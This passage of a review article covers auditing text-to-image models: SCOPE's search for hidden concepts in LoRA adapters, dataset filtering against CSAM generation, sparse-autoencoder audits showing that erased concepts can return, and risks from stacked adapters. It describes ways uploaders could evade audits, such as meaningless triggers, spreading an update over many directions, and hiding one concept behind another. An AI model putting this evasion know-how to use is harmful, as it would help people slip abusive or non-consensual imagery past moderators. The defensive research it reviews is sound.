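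*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, which also searches for revealing prompts. CompCon first looks for a feature that one model draws more often than another. A language model then describes what the prompts that produce this feature have in common, writes new prompts to fit the description, and revises the description based on the results. For example, CompCon found that prompts about strong emotions led a model called PixArt to draw flames where another model didn't. On 60 artificial differences, its first guess at the feature scored 0.60 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. The language model costs about $0.50 for finding the features, plus $0.02 per feature for each round of revision.

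*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's cross-attention maps before and after retraining and searches for the words that make them differ most. After the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on photographs of a dog, the top words included "bible", "dragon" and "devil". With version 2.1, the top words did include "dog", but also "woman" and "car", so an auditor could not have told from the list which word the training was about.

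Some of these words may be noise, because on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the images from before and after retraining were about as similar for the most affected words as for the least affected ones. The search also takes a lot of computation, with 500 optimisation runs for each retrained model in the published tests. A developer worried about side effects may still want such a list of changes, but a moderator needs to know which change the uploader intended.

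### Which words an adapter responds to

Qiu and colleagues call the uploader's main training target the dominant hidden concept. Their method, SCOPE, looks for a prompt that reveals it, and they expect such a prompt to meet three conditions. With the adapter loaded, it should give similar images from different random starts (coherence). Those images should differ from the base model's (distinctiveness). The words should also match the text inputs to which the adapter's weights respond most strongly (alignment). The ideal prompt p has the highest value of

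α · Coherence(p) + β · Distinctiveness(p) + γ · Alignment(p)

where α, β and γ set the importance of each condition. Coherence and distinctiveness require generated images, and nobody could generate images for every possible prompt. SCOPE therefore searches by alignment alone, then generates images for a shortlist.

The search relies on the right singular vectors of the adapter's update, whereas the detector built by Africa and colleagues reads the left ones. If BA is the update to a layer and h is the layer's input, the size of the adapter's response is given by

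‖BAh‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · h)² + σ₂²(v₂ · h)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ · h)²

An input that points along v₁ gets the strongest response for its length, and an input at right angles to all the v's gets none. In the earlier example of an update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), σ₁ is 5 and v₁ is (1, 0). The input (2, 7) gets a response of length 5 × 2 = 10, and the input (0, 7) gets no response.

Right singular vectors are less useful for classifying adapters, but in a layer that takes text as input, the auditor can compare these vectors directly with words.

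SCOPE uses only such layers, namely those in the text encoder and the key and value matrices of cross-attention. The auditor can compute their inputs by running the text encoder, without any denoising. For each token, SCOPE scales the input to length 1, calls it ĥ, and scores it against the layer's first two right singular vectors:

g = (v₁ · ĥ)² × (v₂ · ĥ)²

Because the score is a product, tokens that match both directions tend to score higher than tokens that match only one. For example, a token with squared matches of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.06, while one with 0.8 and 0.01 scores 0.008.

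This approach assumes that whatever the training examples share leaves the strongest trace in the weights. That assumption is reasonable for twenty captioned photographs of one person. It could fail if every caption also contained a stock phrase such as "best quality", since the adapter might respond to the phrase as strongly as to the person's name.

### From words to a shortlist of prompts

SCOPE searches through whole words from the text encoder's vocabulary, new words assembled from two or three fragments, and 3,000 two-word phrases common in a public collection of prompts. The assembled words help with names, which the encoder often splits into fragments. SCOPE groups the layers into the text encoder, the U-Net's downward path, and the U-Net's upward path. For each group, it keeps the 30 words and 20 phrases that score best.

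A full prompt contains three of these words or phrases from each group, nine in all. Even ignoring their order, there are more than seven trillion combinations. SCOPE can't simply take the highest scorers, because the encoder gives a word a different vector depending on the rest of the prompt. It therefore scores each prompt as a whole:

Alignment(p) = (1/9) · Σ R(a, p)

The sum runs over the nine words or phrases a. For each layer in a's group, SCOPE takes the highest value of g among a's tokens, and R(a, p) is the average of these values over the layers.

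An evolutionary search then looks for prompts with high alignment. It starts with 48 random prompts and, in each of 100 generations, recombines the better ones and replaces some of their words. It groups near-identical prompts into families so that variations on one prompt don't dominate the search. Three runs each contribute their five best prompts and up to five more from other families, and SCOPE adds some shortened versions.

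### Comparing images with and without the adapter

For each prompt on the shortlist, SCOPE generates five images with the adapter and five without it, using the same five seeds. Using CLIP to measure similarity, it first discards any prompt for which the adapter's images resemble one another less than the base model's do. It ranks the remaining prompts by

Score(p) = Agreement(p) + 0.5 × Difference(p)

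Agreement is the average similarity between this prompt's images and those from the other remaining prompts, all generated with the adapter. Difference is 1 minus the average similarity between this prompt's images and the base model's images for the remaining prompts. In an invented example, a prompt with an agreement of 0.80 and a difference of 0.40 scores 1.00. A prompt with 0.60 for both scores 0.90, so it ranks lower even though its images are further from the base model's. The agreement term favours a concept that recurs across prompts over a single strange result, but it would also favour a side effect that dominated the shortlist.

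The moderator receives the winning prompt and its images. For an adapter trained on Chun-Li, a video-game character, the prompt included "chunligirl". For one trained on Brad Pitt, it included "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt". For a watercolour style, it combined "watercolour" with phrases about forests. The moderator may not need the exact trigger word, because the images can show the concept.

### How close the prompts came to the hidden concept

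Qiu and colleagues measured success as a distance between images. They generated ten reference images with the adapter's true trigger and averaged their CLIP vectors into one direction, μ, of length 1. They then generated ten images with the discovered prompt and computed

Distance = 1 − average of (y · μ)

where y is the CLIP vector of one of those ten images, also scaled to length 1. Lower is better, but even the true trigger would not normally give zero, because images of the same person vary.

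The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable triggers, such as a person's name. The published rates are consistent with a total of 51 adapters.

| Method | Given images of the concept | Real people | Synthetic people | Anime characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | No | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| PEZ | Yes | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | No | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
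| DriftScope | No | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| CompCon | No | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |

SCOPE came much closer to the undisclosed concept than the three difference-finding methods did, and it also beat PEZ, which recovers a prompt from images. PEZ was given images of the concept but never used the adapter, so its prompts could not take advantage of anything specific to the adapter's training.

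In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues replaced SCOPE's search with random words from its vocabulary but kept the image comparison. The random words gave an average distance of 0.393, barely worse than VisDiff's 0.383. None of the three difference-finding methods was designed for this task. The result supports the argument that a change in the model need not reveal its purpose.

The distances don't prove that the images show the right person, because CLIP measures broad visual similarity and may place images of two different women close together if they have similar hair and clothes. SCOPE used the same CLIP model to choose its prompts, which may have given it a slight advantage. A face-recognition program or human judges would provide better evidence, but the study used neither.

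The cue may also have been unusually easy to recover from the locally trained adapters. Training starts from a random matrix that distorts the right singular vectors, and the distortion should be smaller at higher ranks. For inputs of 768 numbers, the cosine between v₁ and the true cue after one training step would be roughly 0.14 at rank 16 and 0.38 at rank 128. Later training can change this. But Qiu and colleagues trained all their own adapters at rank 128, and Africa and colleagues found that rank in only 1.7% of the adapters whose rank they could read. It is somewhat reassuring that SCOPE did well on the anime adapters, which came from sharing sites.

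### Which steps matter

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the search. Without the image comparison, the average distance rose only from 0.114 to 0.130. Removing just the agreement term raised it to 0.208, probably because SCOPE then tended to select images that were merely odd.

The choice of directions also matters. Replacing the first two right singular vectors with two random directions raised the distance to 0.334, and replacing them with the last two raised it to 0.398. Using one or four leading vectors instead of two made little difference. Random combinations of the selected words and phrases already reached a distance of 0.135, so choosing good words seems to matter more than evolving the prompts.

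Qiu and colleagues report no running times. The basic search scores 14,400 prompts per adapter, and occasional word-by-word refinement could add up to about 350,000 more. Scoring a prompt requires only a pass through the text encoder, which takes much less computation than generating an image. The shortlist can contain up to 48 prompts, which would require 480 images, so SCOPE is easier to justify for a suspicious adapter than for every upload.

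### One right concept and one wrong one

The researchers also turned SCOPE into a yes-or-no test. They compared the images from each discovered prompt with references for the true concept and for one other concept, and counted a distance of 0.3 or less as a match. PAIA and PEZ took images of each concept as input.

| Method | Correct decisions out of 102 | Accuracy | Concepts missed | False alarms |
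|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 100 | 0.980 | 1 | 1 |
| PAIA | 97 | 0.951 | 0 | 5 |
| PEZ | 96 | 0.941 | 4 | 2 |

The counts come from the published rates. SCOPE's lead over PAIA is three decisions, which could easily be chance. The researchers also had to write their own version of PAIA because its code isn't public.

This is an easy test because each method had to reject only one wrong concept per adapter. For an adapter trained on one actress, a method might correctly reject a cartoon character but wrongly flag a similar-looking actress. Qiu and colleagues say that they chose the wrong concept by a fixed rule, but they do not say that the rule picked one similar to the right concept. Even at SCOPE's rate of one false alarm in 51, a list of 1,000 names would produce about 20 false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

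PEZ may also have done so well because of the test. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, where the wrong concepts were other celebrities, it reached only 75% accuracy on celebrities. The judges in that study also worked from collected pictures or names, whereas Qiu and colleagues compared generated images with other generated images. For Chun-Li, PEZ produced generic anime characters rather than her, which might still pass a test with only one wrong alternative. A moderator working from a complainant's photographs would face a harder comparison.

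### Other base models and concealed triggers

SCOPE also worked on SDXL, with average distances of 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for synthetic people and 0.173 for anime characters. It was less accurate for artistic styles, where the average distance was 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL.

The researchers did not test SCOPE on FLUX, where text and image tokens pass through attention together. After the first such layer, the text vectors depend partly on the latent image, so an auditor can no longer compute them from the prompt alone. SCOPE would need a substantial change to work on FLUX.

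To test whether SCOPE depends on readable triggers, Qiu and colleagues retrained the adapters for real and synthetic people with the same pictures and training settings, but replaced the names with meaningless strings of letters and digits. The average distance across both base models rose from 0.129 to 0.252, and for synthetic people on SDXL it reached 0.358. SCOPE assembles words only from alphabetic fragments, so it can't reconstruct a trigger that contains digits and has to reach the concept through other words. The captions may help, because they always put a class word after the trigger. A trigger made only of letters, such as "ohwx", might be easier to find.

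The researchers also tried a deliberate attack. They added a penalty during training to spread each update over many directions, using the measure

Concentration = Σσⱼ⁴ / (Σσⱼ²)²

This measure is 1 if the update has a single direction and 1/r if it is equally strong in r directions. The penalty lowered its average from 0.127 to 0.013, which is like going from about 8 equally strong directions to about 77. Yet the average distance for SCOPE's prompts rose only from 0.112 to 0.162.

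The published percentages are consistent with 29 attacked adapters. Of these, 25 could still produce their concept, and SCOPE missed only one of the 25. With so few adapters, the true miss rate could be around 20%. The attacked adapters also kept their readable names, so the test doesn't show what happens when an uploader combines this attack with a meaningless trigger.

### Several concepts, or no text layers

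SCOPE looks for one dominant concept, but an adapter may teach several, in which case SCOPE could return the strongest and miss the rest. An uploader could exploit this by training an adapter heavily on a harmless character and more lightly on a private individual. PAIA can check for each concept if the auditor has pictures of it.

Two equally strong concepts in one adapter might be even harder to find. If one occupied v₁ and the other v₂, a word for either concept would match only one direction and score close to zero. An auditor could try scoring the directions separately, or remove the directions already explained and search again. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such adapters may need repeated or broader searches, but did not test any.

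SCOPE cannot search an adapter that changes only visual layers. About a fifth of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed changed only feed-forward or projection layers, so SCOPE could not search them unless some of those layers were in the text encoder. VisDiff and CompCon would still work because they examine the images, but they would not show which difference was intended. A detector trained on the left singular vectors of those layers could suggest a category but not describe an unfamiliar concept.

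SCOPE's vocabulary is also limited to short English words and phrases, so it may miss a concept tied to words in another language. Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### When the shortlist cannot be rendered

An auditor can't lawfully use the full method on an adapter that may be specialised in CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that even a failed attempt to generate such images is illegal in the United States and elsewhere. SCOPE selects prompts that should bring out what the adapter learned, so if the adapter learned child abuse, generating images from the shortlist could produce new abuse material. The auditor may not know this in advance, but would find it hard to claim ignorance if the shortlist contained words for children and sexual acts.

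The search doesn't have this problem, because it runs only the text encoder and never creates a latent image. An auditor could stop there and read the shortlist of prompts. The average distance of 0.130 without the image comparison suggests that the prompts contain most of the useful information, but the researchers obtained that figure by generating images from them and did not test whether a person could identify the concept from the words alone. "Braddepitt" is easy to recognise, but a list of loosely related words for an adapter with a meaningless trigger might not be. Authorised testers could test this without generating any images by comparing shortlists from known CSAM adapters with what those adapters were trained on.

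## Base models, erased concepts and combined adapters

Methods such as PAIA and SCOPE, which examine adapters, rely on the adapter being a small change to a known model. A base model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned from a vast range of captioned pictures, so it has no single training target for an auditor to find. There is also usually no untouched version to compare it with.

An auditor can examine a base model's training data and the images it generates. If the developer has edited the model to remove a concept, the auditor may also be able to compare the model before and after the edit.

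### How permitted concepts combine

Much of a base model's usefulness comes from its ability to draw combinations that appear in none of its training pictures, such as a fox reading a newspaper on the Moon. A thousand subjects and a thousand settings make a million pairs, and a training set is unlikely to cover them all.

The way a prompt steers generation helps to explain how this works. Let ε̂(z) be the noise that the model predicts in a latent z with an empty prompt, and ε̂(z, a) its prediction when the prompt names a concept a. The difference between the two is the concept's effect. If two concepts a and b act independently, the prediction for both together is roughly

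ε̂(z, a, b) ≈ ε̂(z) + [ε̂(z, a) − ε̂(z)] + [ε̂(z, b) − ε̂(z)]

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0.10 with an empty prompt, 0.30 for "horse" and 0.05 for "top hat". The formula gives 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25 for a horse in a top hat, even if no training image showed one. A real network processes the whole prompt at once and doesn't follow the formula exactly, which may be one reason some combinations come out badly.

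CSAM also combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, so removing known abuse images from the training data may not be enough to prevent a model from generating it. A developer would have to remove at least one of the two concepts.

### Filtering children out of the training data

The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the non-profits' recommendations. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, notes that removing children is also a common proposal in public debate. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.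 They filtered out children instead of sexual content because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. They chose one that combined a model that answers questions about a picture with a list of 556 words for children. It flagged a picture if either method found a child. The word search also matched parts of words, so a search for "brat" would catch "celebration". They applied this filter to two public collections, CC3M and LAION-Face.

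| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the collection | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated share showing a child | 7% | 12% |
| Share of those that the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left | About 9,800 | About 519,000 |

By these estimates, about three quarters of the pictures removed from CC3M showed no child. A more sensitive method for LAION-Face detected 92.4% of the children in a sample, but labelling the whole collection with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. Commercial models train on billions of pictures, and a filter of this quality would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection that size.

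Creţu and colleagues then trained image models on the filtered and unfiltered collections. Both models in each pair used the Stable Diffusion 1 design, with the same starting weights and order of training pictures, so any difference between them should come from the filter. The benign proxy was a child wearing glasses, and paid raters scored how confident they were that each generated image showed one.

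The researchers measured difficulty by calculating Q, the number of attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. With prompts they wrote themselves, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts lowered these figures to 9 and 7. After fine-tuning, a user would need only one more attempt with the filtered CC3M model than with the unfiltered one, and no more with the filtered LAION-Face model than with its unfiltered version. In a smaller test, the researchers taught the models the faces of three child actors, and filtering made no detectable difference.

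Filtering did clearly make young children harder to generate. Raters judged the children from unfiltered models to be about 7 or 8 years old on average and those from filtered models to be about 15, which still counts as a child under the law. Fine-tuning brought the average back down to about 11 on CC3M and 10 on LAION-Face.

The figures for Q are probably low, because an image counted as a success even if a rater was only slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. People are also likely to disagree most about figures who look 15 or older. If a stricter standard halved the success rate of the filtered CC3M model, Q would rise from 12 to about 26, which would still take only minutes on ordinary hardware.

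The filter also affected concepts that often appear alongside children. The LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models drew older women when the prompt was "mother". A less strict filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others.

### A concept the model had never seen

To test whether a perfect filter would solve the problem, Creţu and colleagues chose a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have learned. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character, first appeared after the model was trained. They prompted the model with the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After they trained an adapter on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

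The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled into "Gtriiaostp". Training only the diffusion network taught the model the character, but the model could not reliably add glasses. When they trained the text encoder as well, 85 of 100 images succeeded. The model's ability to combine a new concept with an old one therefore seems to depend partly on how well the text encoder handles the new word.

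One of the researchers judged these images, and a cartoon cat in glasses is very different from CSAM. But the test doesn't depend on the quality of any filter, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models whose weights anyone can download.

It follows that asking whether an open-weight model "can" produce a concept is not very informative, since with enough retraining the answer will usually be yes. Creţu and colleagues propose asking how long it would take. If adapting the model takes time t₁ and each attempt takes time t₂, the model is secure against a given approach when

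t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years. For an open-weight model, they argue, adaptation should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. No method in their study came close to this. Each adaptation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

For a closed model, which users normally can't adapt, Q, the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of success, has to be very large. At five seconds per image, an attacker would make about 126 million attempts in 20 years. An auditor would find it hard to show that a model met this standard by generating images. The success rate would be about 3/Q, and by the formula for clean samples, the auditor would need about Q clean images to rule out a higher rate. The auditor would therefore need about 126 million clean images, which would still cover only one way of writing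 prompts.

### Unmodified models that depict minors unasked

A base model can also produce a forbidden combination when the user asked for something else. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) gave six popular models prompts for erotic images of adults, then used age-estimation software to judge the people in the results. They generated 400,000 images, according to *AI image generators unintentionally produce images of minors* (2026), an announcement from ATHENE, the German cybersecurity research centre behind the study. All six models produced people whom the software classed as minors, and the share of problematic images reached 36%.

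This is evidence of tendency as well as capability, because nobody fine-tuned the models or wrote prompts to elicit images of children. The models may have learned to associate sexual images with youthful faces, or they may simply draw adults who look young.

The study's design reduces the legal and human difficulties of testing for CSAM, because the researchers asked only for images of adults and software can estimate ages without a person studying each picture. Some legal risk remains, since ATHENE warns that possessing CSAM, even unintentionally, can be a crime in Germany. ATHENE doesn't explain in its announcement how the researchers dealt with the images that their software classed as showing minors.

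In the comparison by Creţu and colleagues, a commercial age-estimation tool wrongly found a child in 7.1% of the pictures without one and missed 13.9% of the pictures that had one. At those rates, a measured share of 36% would correspond to a true share of about 37%, while a measured share of 7% could consist entirely of mistakes. Göller and Steinebach used different software and images, so these corrections are only a guide. They suggest that mistakes alone don't explain the highest figures and that low figures are less reliable.

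The researchers advise users to avoid words such as "teenager" and to list "child" or "minor" among the things the model should leave out. Auditors could take the same precautions, because a moderator who generates adult content to test whether an adapter is pornographic might accidentally create illegal images, even with no reason to suspect that the adapter has anything to do with children.

### Why clean images do not show that a concept is gone

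A developer who finds an unwanted concept in a finished model can try to remove it by concept erasure, which changes the weights so that the model no longer depicts the concept. The developer usually checks this by generating images from prompts that name the concept. For example, if the prompt "a cat on a sofa" produces no cats, the erasure seems to have worked.

Many erasure methods change only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. Such an edit might give "cat" the same effect as "animal", or almost no effect. The other layers keep their weights, and so retain whatever they learned about fur, whiskers and the way a cat sits. The model needs much of this to draw foxes and tigers, so a developer would not want to delete all of it. If the edited model's images contain no cats, this shows only that one route to the concept no longer works.

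Lu and colleagues distinguish between interfering with the guidance towards a concept and making the concept itself less likely. An auditor can't tell the two apart using images from ordinary prompts. If the erased concept is cats, for example, both produce pictures without cats. Several audits have shown that suppressed concepts can reappear under altered conditions.

### Testing the features that weakened

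Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, a paper from November 2026, examine the activations for signs of what an erasure changed. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list:

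h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training adjusts the directions so that the rebuilt activations match the real ones as closely as possible. Shi and colleagues used four times as many features as activations and allowed at most 32 of them to be nonzero at a time.

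For example, suppose there are two activations and three learned directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor the second description because it uses one feature instead of two. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to something a person could name, such as fur.

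The audit needs both the original model and the erased one. It runs them on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. A feature that averages 2.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs in the original model has a contrast of 2.0. If it averages 0.9 and 0.5 after the erasure, its contrast has fallen to 0.4. SAE-Audit selects about 30 features that responded consistently to the concept in the original model and weakened most after the erasure.

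The audit then generates images with the erased model while restoring the selected features to roughly their original strength. The weights and prompts stay the same, and the test scenes differ from those used to select the features. For comparison, the audit changes randomly chosen features by the same amounts. If the concept returns only when the selected features are restored, general disturbance of the network can't explain it.

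Shi and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of them (ESD-x, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure) change only cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes only other layers. The 13 concepts included nudity, everyday objects such as cats and bicycles, the styles of painters such as Monet, and protected logos and characters such as Pikachu, giving 78 combinations of concept and method. Eleven combinations had too few cases suitable for testing. Across all 78, the erased model still generated the concept from an ordinary prompt in about a fifth of the cases.

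A concept counted as recovered if detection software found it in at least 20 percentage points more images than with random features and it passed a statistical test.

| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered | Images showing the concept, original model | With selected features restored | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 100% | 68% | 4% |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 | 71% | 24% | 1% |
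| Characters and logos | 20 | 9 | 94% | 17% | 1% |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 91% | 66% | 5% |
| All | 67 | 40 | 89% | 40% | 2% |

The audit excluded cases in which the erasure had plainly failed, so 0% of images showed the erased concept when no features were restored. With restored features, nudity returned in 48% to 77% of images for all five erasure methods that the researchers could test on it.

The total of 40 is generous because the "Recovered" column counts a success under either of two rules for choosing which layers to examine. Shi and colleagues ran each test with both rules. One rule alone gave 22 recoveries and the other 37. The percentages of images come from the more successful rule, which brought the concept back in 40% of images, compared with 21% for the less successful one.

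ESD-u held up better than the other methods. Five of its 13 erased concepts were recovered, compared with 35 of 54 for the five methods that change cross-attention. This fits the idea that blocking the prompt's influence leaves more of the concept in the model. But ESD-u is only one method, so the result doesn't show that the choice of layers made the difference.

### Weaker results in fresh tests

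The researchers call their main experiment exploratory because they made some choices after seeing results on the test images. They therefore ran two new tests with the procedure fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the selected features brought the concept back in 7 of 48 images (about 15%), and random features did so in none. This result falls short of the 20-point threshold for a recovery, whereas the rate for the same concept and method in the main experiment was 76%. The main experiment's rates probably overestimate what an auditor would find in a new case.

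The other fresh test used FLUX.1-schnell after an erasure method called Double Projections had removed the English springer, a dog breed. The breed appeared in 11 of 48 images with the selected features and in 8 of 48 with random ones. A difference of three images could easily be due to chance, so there is still little evidence that the audit works on newer models.

Detection software can also mistake a fragment for the concept. Some images it accepted contained cat fur but no cat, and some bicycle pictures had become patterns of repeated frames. Of the 40 recoveries, 31 also kept the scene described in the prompt, by a measure of image similarity. More convincing evidence comes from three people who looked at a sample of images for the erased cats. They found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images with the selected features and in 1 of 20 with random ones.

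It is harder to tell where the returning cat comes from. The restored values come from the original model, which could draw cats, so the audit supplies information about them. In one control, the audit could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The erased model may have retained information about cats and needed only a signal to use it, or it may have assembled a cat from the information the audit provided. Shi and colleagues leave this open and claim only that the erased model still responds to the signal.

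Researchers could narrow this down by sending the same signal to a model that had never learned the concept. Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of models in which the two members differed only in their training pictures. Researchers could train a similar pair, one with and one without a harmless concept that is easy to filter out completely, and restore the features in the model trained without it. If the concept appeared there too, its return in an erased model would be weak evidence of what the erasure had left behind. If it didn't appear, that might mean only that the signal didn't fit, since two separately trained models may represent things differently.

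If an audit fails to bring back a concept, that doesn't prove the concept was removed either. The audit seemed unable to bring back most artistic styles, but a cruder intervention, which used the average difference in activations without a sparse autoencoder, brought styles back in 37% of images, compared with 24% for the audit's selected features. It recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the audit had not. Style may be spread over too many features for a selection of 30 to capture.

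### Closed services and downloadable weights

When a company offers its model only through a website, users can send prompts but can't alter activations, so they can't recover a concept that returns only when activations are altered. For such a company, the more urgent finding is that the erased models still drew the concept from ordinary prompts in about a fifth of cases. Testing with a wide range of prompts is therefore a better use of its time than examining features.

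The reply holds only if the weights stay private and users can only enter prompts. Creţu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. A company may also later publish a model it built for its own website. Either kind of access makes it easier to generate a concept that remains in the weights, even if the website's users never saw it.

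Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with altered activations or retrain it. But SAE-Audit also needs the original model, and someone who has that can usually use it to generate the concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is freely available, so recovering nudity from an erased copy gives nobody a new ability. The audit matters most when a developer plans to release only the erased version. The developer has both models and can run the audit before release, while people who download the erased model would need another way to restore the concept.

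Fine-tuning is one such way, and the Sprigatito experiment suggests that it can succeed even when there is nothing left to recover. How completely a concept was erased still seems to matter for open-weight models, because retraining requires pictures and some effort, and a model that has lost the concept may need more of both than one that has only lost the link between the concept and its name. A developer would learn more from measuring that difference than from a list of recovered features. Shi and colleagues cite work on reversing erasure by light fine-tuning, but their audit doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't measure it.

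### Adapters that are harmless one at a time

When a user loads two adapters that change the same layer, the software adds both corrections to its weights:

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The user chooses the strengths s₁ and s₂. Loading adapters together this way is often called stacking. Merging means saving the result as a new file, which other people can use without knowing what went into it.

The model can combine concepts from two adapters much as it combines two words in a prompt. If one adapter supplies a private individual's face and another supplies adult sexual content, accurate audits of the separate files would not reveal what the two can produce together. This can happen without either uploader intending it, and even a better detector may find no trace of the combination in either file.

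Testing every combination of adapters in advance is impractical. Yuan and colleagues collected records of 100,200 Civitai adapters, which could form about 5 billion pairs. Many of those pairs would not work because the adapters were made for different base models, but users can also load three or more adapters and vary their strengths.

If the base model of a merged file is known, an auditor could subtract W from W′ to get the total change and treat it as one large adapter. But the total doesn't show which parts came from which adapter. Suppose two adapters both respond to the cue (1, 0). The first adds the direction (1, 0) with strength 3, and the second adds (0, 1) with strength 4. Their sum is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), whose single direction, (0.6, 0.8), belongs to neither adapter. A detector that reads only the strongest direction in each layer, like the one built by Africa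 and colleagues, could find a partial match with both concepts or miss both.

Merging an adapter can also suppress a concept. MACE, one of the erasure methods in the sparse autoencoder study, trains LoRA corrections for this purpose and fuses them into the model. An auditor who finds a merged adapter in a base model therefore can't assume that it added anything unwanted.

Published tests of adapter audits provide little evidence about combined adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded them. Yuan and colleagues and Africa and colleagues tested adapters that had learned mixed content, but each had learned it from a single training set. Gaussian probing could in principle run on a model with two adapters loaded, but a classifier trained on single adapters might misclassify the result.

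The most direct evidence comes from adding one adapter to a base model. In the Sprigatito test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw glasses but not the character, and the adapter's training pictures presumably showed the character without glasses. With the adapter added, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. Two adapters may combine less reliably, because their changes to the same layer can interfere with each other. Researchers could measure this lawfully by combining adapters for harmless concepts, such as a cartoon character and an unusual hat, and checking whether audits of the separate files predict which combinations work.

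Until someone can make that prediction, the best time to check a combination is when a user creates it. A service that runs adapters on its own computers can detect which ones a user has loaded together, then refuse a risky pair or inspect the images. A site that only offers downloads can check each file, but not the combinations users make after downloading.

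## Screening uploads on model-hosting sites

A hosting site is a natural place to audit adapters because it handles each one before the public can download it, but the volume makes this difficult. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai has reported that hundreds of thousands of new adapters were trained in a single month. If 200,000 a month were uploaded for publication, one would arrive every 13 seconds.

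### What uploaders disclose

The easiest evidence to check is the record that comes with the file, but it is often incomplete. Only about a fifth of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed had a detailed training log, and most of the adapters that Yuan and colleagues surveyed listed no trigger word. A detailed log includes how often captions and trigger words appeared in training. A moderator who finds a private person's name in most of the captions has a strong lead without running any test.

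Some facts about an adapter are harder to falsify than others. Africa and colleagues read the rank and the list of changed layers from the weight files for more than 91% of the adapters. They took the base model from the uploader's description. An uploader can lie about the base model, but the adapter's matrices have to fit that model's layers, so a site can easily detect a FLUX adapter labelled as one for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

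Each base model needs its own detector, so a site has to know which base models its uploaders use. Detectors for FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 would cover about 91% of the adapters for which Africa and colleagues could identify a base model, but the mix varies between collections. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the dominant base in the Civitai survey by Yuan and colleagues.

Records also give a rough idea of how many models depict real people. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) covers more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from Civitai. Qiu and colleagues cite it for the figure that about 15% of Civitai files are flagged as targeting real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports a search of names, descriptions and tags on Civitai and Hugging Face, another large hosting site. It found that 96% of the deepfake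 models targeted women, and that many records contained signs of an intent to make sexual images without consent. Making such a model can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Studies like these can miss models whose uploaders hide the subject in the records, so the true share may be higher. The records also show what uploaders say a model is for, which doesn't prove what they trained it on or measure what it can produce.

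### What the sites do about it

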